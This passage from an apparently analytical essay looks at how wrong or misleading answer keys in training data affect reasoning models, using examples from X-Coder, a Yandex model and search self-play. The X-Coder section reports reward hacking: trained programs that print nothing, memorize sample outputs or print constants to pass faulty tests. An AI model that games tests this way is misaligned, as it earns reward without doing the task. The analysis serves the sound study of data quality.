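Together with R-Zero's comparison of valid and invalid questions, these results strongly suggest that wrong keys do harm. They also show that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the keys are right, particularly when a Qwen model is tested on mathematics. None of the three papers tests search agents on factual questions, where a solver can't rely on a better style of calculation.

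### Random errors and errors a solver can learn

As Wilson and colleagues argued, wrong keys do the most harm when their errors push the solver the same way. Take one kind of question, and let *e* be the share of its keys that are wrong. Let *s* be the share of those wrong keys that follow from a single mistaken rule. Over many such questions, attempts that give the true answer earn an average reward of 1 − *e*, and attempts that follow the mistaken rule earn *e* × *s*. Training favours the true answer as long as

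*e* < 1 ÷ (1 + *s*)

This simple model assumes that the solver applies what it learns from one question to others of the same kind. If no single rule accounts for more than a tenth of the errors, correct keys outnumber the keys that follow any one wrong rule until 91% of all keys are wrong. That threshold drops to 50% if one rule accounts for all the errors.

One kind of question in a dataset can easily have wrong keys half the time, though few datasets are that bad overall. Suppose a question writer takes the latest year on a page as the year a library opened. If the library has since been renovated, that is usually the renovation year. If renovated libraries make up 5% of the questions, 70% of their keys are wrong, and all other keys are correct, the error rate for the whole dataset is only 3.5%. A solver can still learn to give the renovation year, because that answer earns a reward more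 often than the true one. An audit of 100 questions would find three or four of these errors, and anyone who checked only the total would consider it acceptable and miss the problem with renovated libraries.

X-Coder's tests had the same kind of fault. A program that prints nothing would pass every test whose expected output is empty, so a solver could have earned rewards without solving those tasks. Wu and colleagues found similar shortcuts in 60 of the 700 programs they checked from the trained model. Of these, 56 contained memorized sample outputs and four printed a constant or a near-meaningless guess. All but one of the 60 failed the benchmark's hidden tests, but faulty tests might have rewarded some of them.

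Scattered errors do less damage in programming tasks than in factual questions. In X-Coder, the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, so one wrong test among 20 lowers a correct program's reward only to 0.95. All eight attempts at a task are also scored on the same tests, so an error that affects them equally cancels out when GRPO subtracts their average reward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help when an error affects some solutions more than others. A factual question usually has a single answer key, so if the key is wrong, there are no other tests to offset the error.

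### Correct answers that teach the wrong lesson

Some training questions are harmful even though their answers are true. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes two examples. The Yandex team took questions and answers from a search system, whose models write answers from retrieved pages, and added them to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

One Russian question about crows and their eggs could mean how many eggs they lay, how long they sit on them or when they breed. The stored answer was that a hooded crow lays four to six eggs between late March and May. After training, the team asked the model a similar question, intending to find out how long incubation takes, and the model gave the number of eggs. It gave the breeding season when the prompt began with one unrelated question and answer as an example, and gave the incubation period of 18–19 days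 only when there were two examples.

The other problem was repetition. Answers about people's ages kept including unrequested dates. For example, the answer about the film director Andrei Tarkovsky's age also gave his dates of birth and death. After the model was trained on such answers, a single example that gave Pushkin's year of birth could mislead it. When it was then asked the age of the poet Lermontov, it answered "1814", the year he was born, though it still gave ages for living people.

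An annotator who checked only whether each answer was true and supported would pass items with ambiguous questions or a repeated answer format. Answering a question before seeing the key can reveal ambiguity, if the annotator reads the question differently. A repeated format is harder to catch because no single item is wrong, so someone has to compare many answers of the same type.

After the Yandex team rewrote the questions and answers in different styles and contexts and retrained the model, both effects disappeared in the examples the team tested. Rewriting probably weakened the link between particular words and particular answers without making the original questions clearer. The team doesn't report how many of the search-generated questions were ambiguous, and it tested too few examples to show how common the effects were. In RLVR, rewriting the answer would not be enough. If the key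 to the crow question is "four to six", a solver that gives the incubation period gets no reward, however the key is phrased.

In another of the team's experiments, all the long training questions had their answers in the accompanying documents, and the model came to rely on documents too heavily. Adding irrelevant documents to factual questions then lowered its scores by 30–40%. After the team included training questions with irrelevant documents, the drop was only 10%. An audit of individual keys would have missed the problem because it came from what the first dataset left out, and every question in that dataset could have been sound.

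### Stricter checks or more questions

Each additional check takes computing time and discards some sound questions. Results from Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much losing those questions matters. They trained a model on worked solutions to generated tasks, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 43.7% with 32,000 tasks to 62.7% with 200,000, or about 7 points for each doubling. Adding more solutions per task did not make up for having fewer tasks. Training on 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than training on 16,000 with four each, and 8,000 with eight each did worst.

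The same system discards the 36.9% of tasks on which GPT-5 passes none of the tests. If those tasks were as good as the rest, discarding them would lose about 5 points at that rate of improvement. Many are surely faulty, so the real loss is smaller, but a filter this strict has to remove a lot of bad tasks to be worthwhile. The estimate comes from training on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning may benefit less from a larger set.

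A check can recover some of the computing time it uses, because a faulty question wastes every attempt the solver makes at it. Suppose one verifier run takes as much computing time as one attempt, and the solver makes eight attempts per question. If one question in ten is faulty and the verifier catches it, ten runs save eight attempts. The check saves as much time as it uses when one question in eight is faulty. Once the error rate falls to 2%, catching a faulty question takes 50 runs and saves only eight attempts, so a further check has to be justified by the harm that wrong keys do.

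The first check on a question therefore usually brings the most benefit for the effort. In Search Self-play, training without a check brought almost no improvement. Some improvements also need no extra runs. Wu and colleagues set the expected outputs by a vote among four solutions. Taking two solutions from each of two model families, instead of all four from one model, raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6%, removing about a quarter of the errors.

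After that, what to do next depends on the kind of error that remains. If the audit finds scattered mistakes in a few per cent of the keys, more questions will probably help the solver more than another verifier would, because scattered errors largely cancel. If the mistakes share a cause, more questions from the same writer will repeat them, so the developer should fix the cause before generating any more. People's time is best spent finding such causes. Checking took 24 minutes per question for BrowseComp-Plus, and at that rate one person could review 500 questions in 200 hours.

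Test sets justify much stricter checking than training sets because they are small enough for people to read in full and every wrong key directly affects the score. If 15% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model that scores 95% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on many questions.
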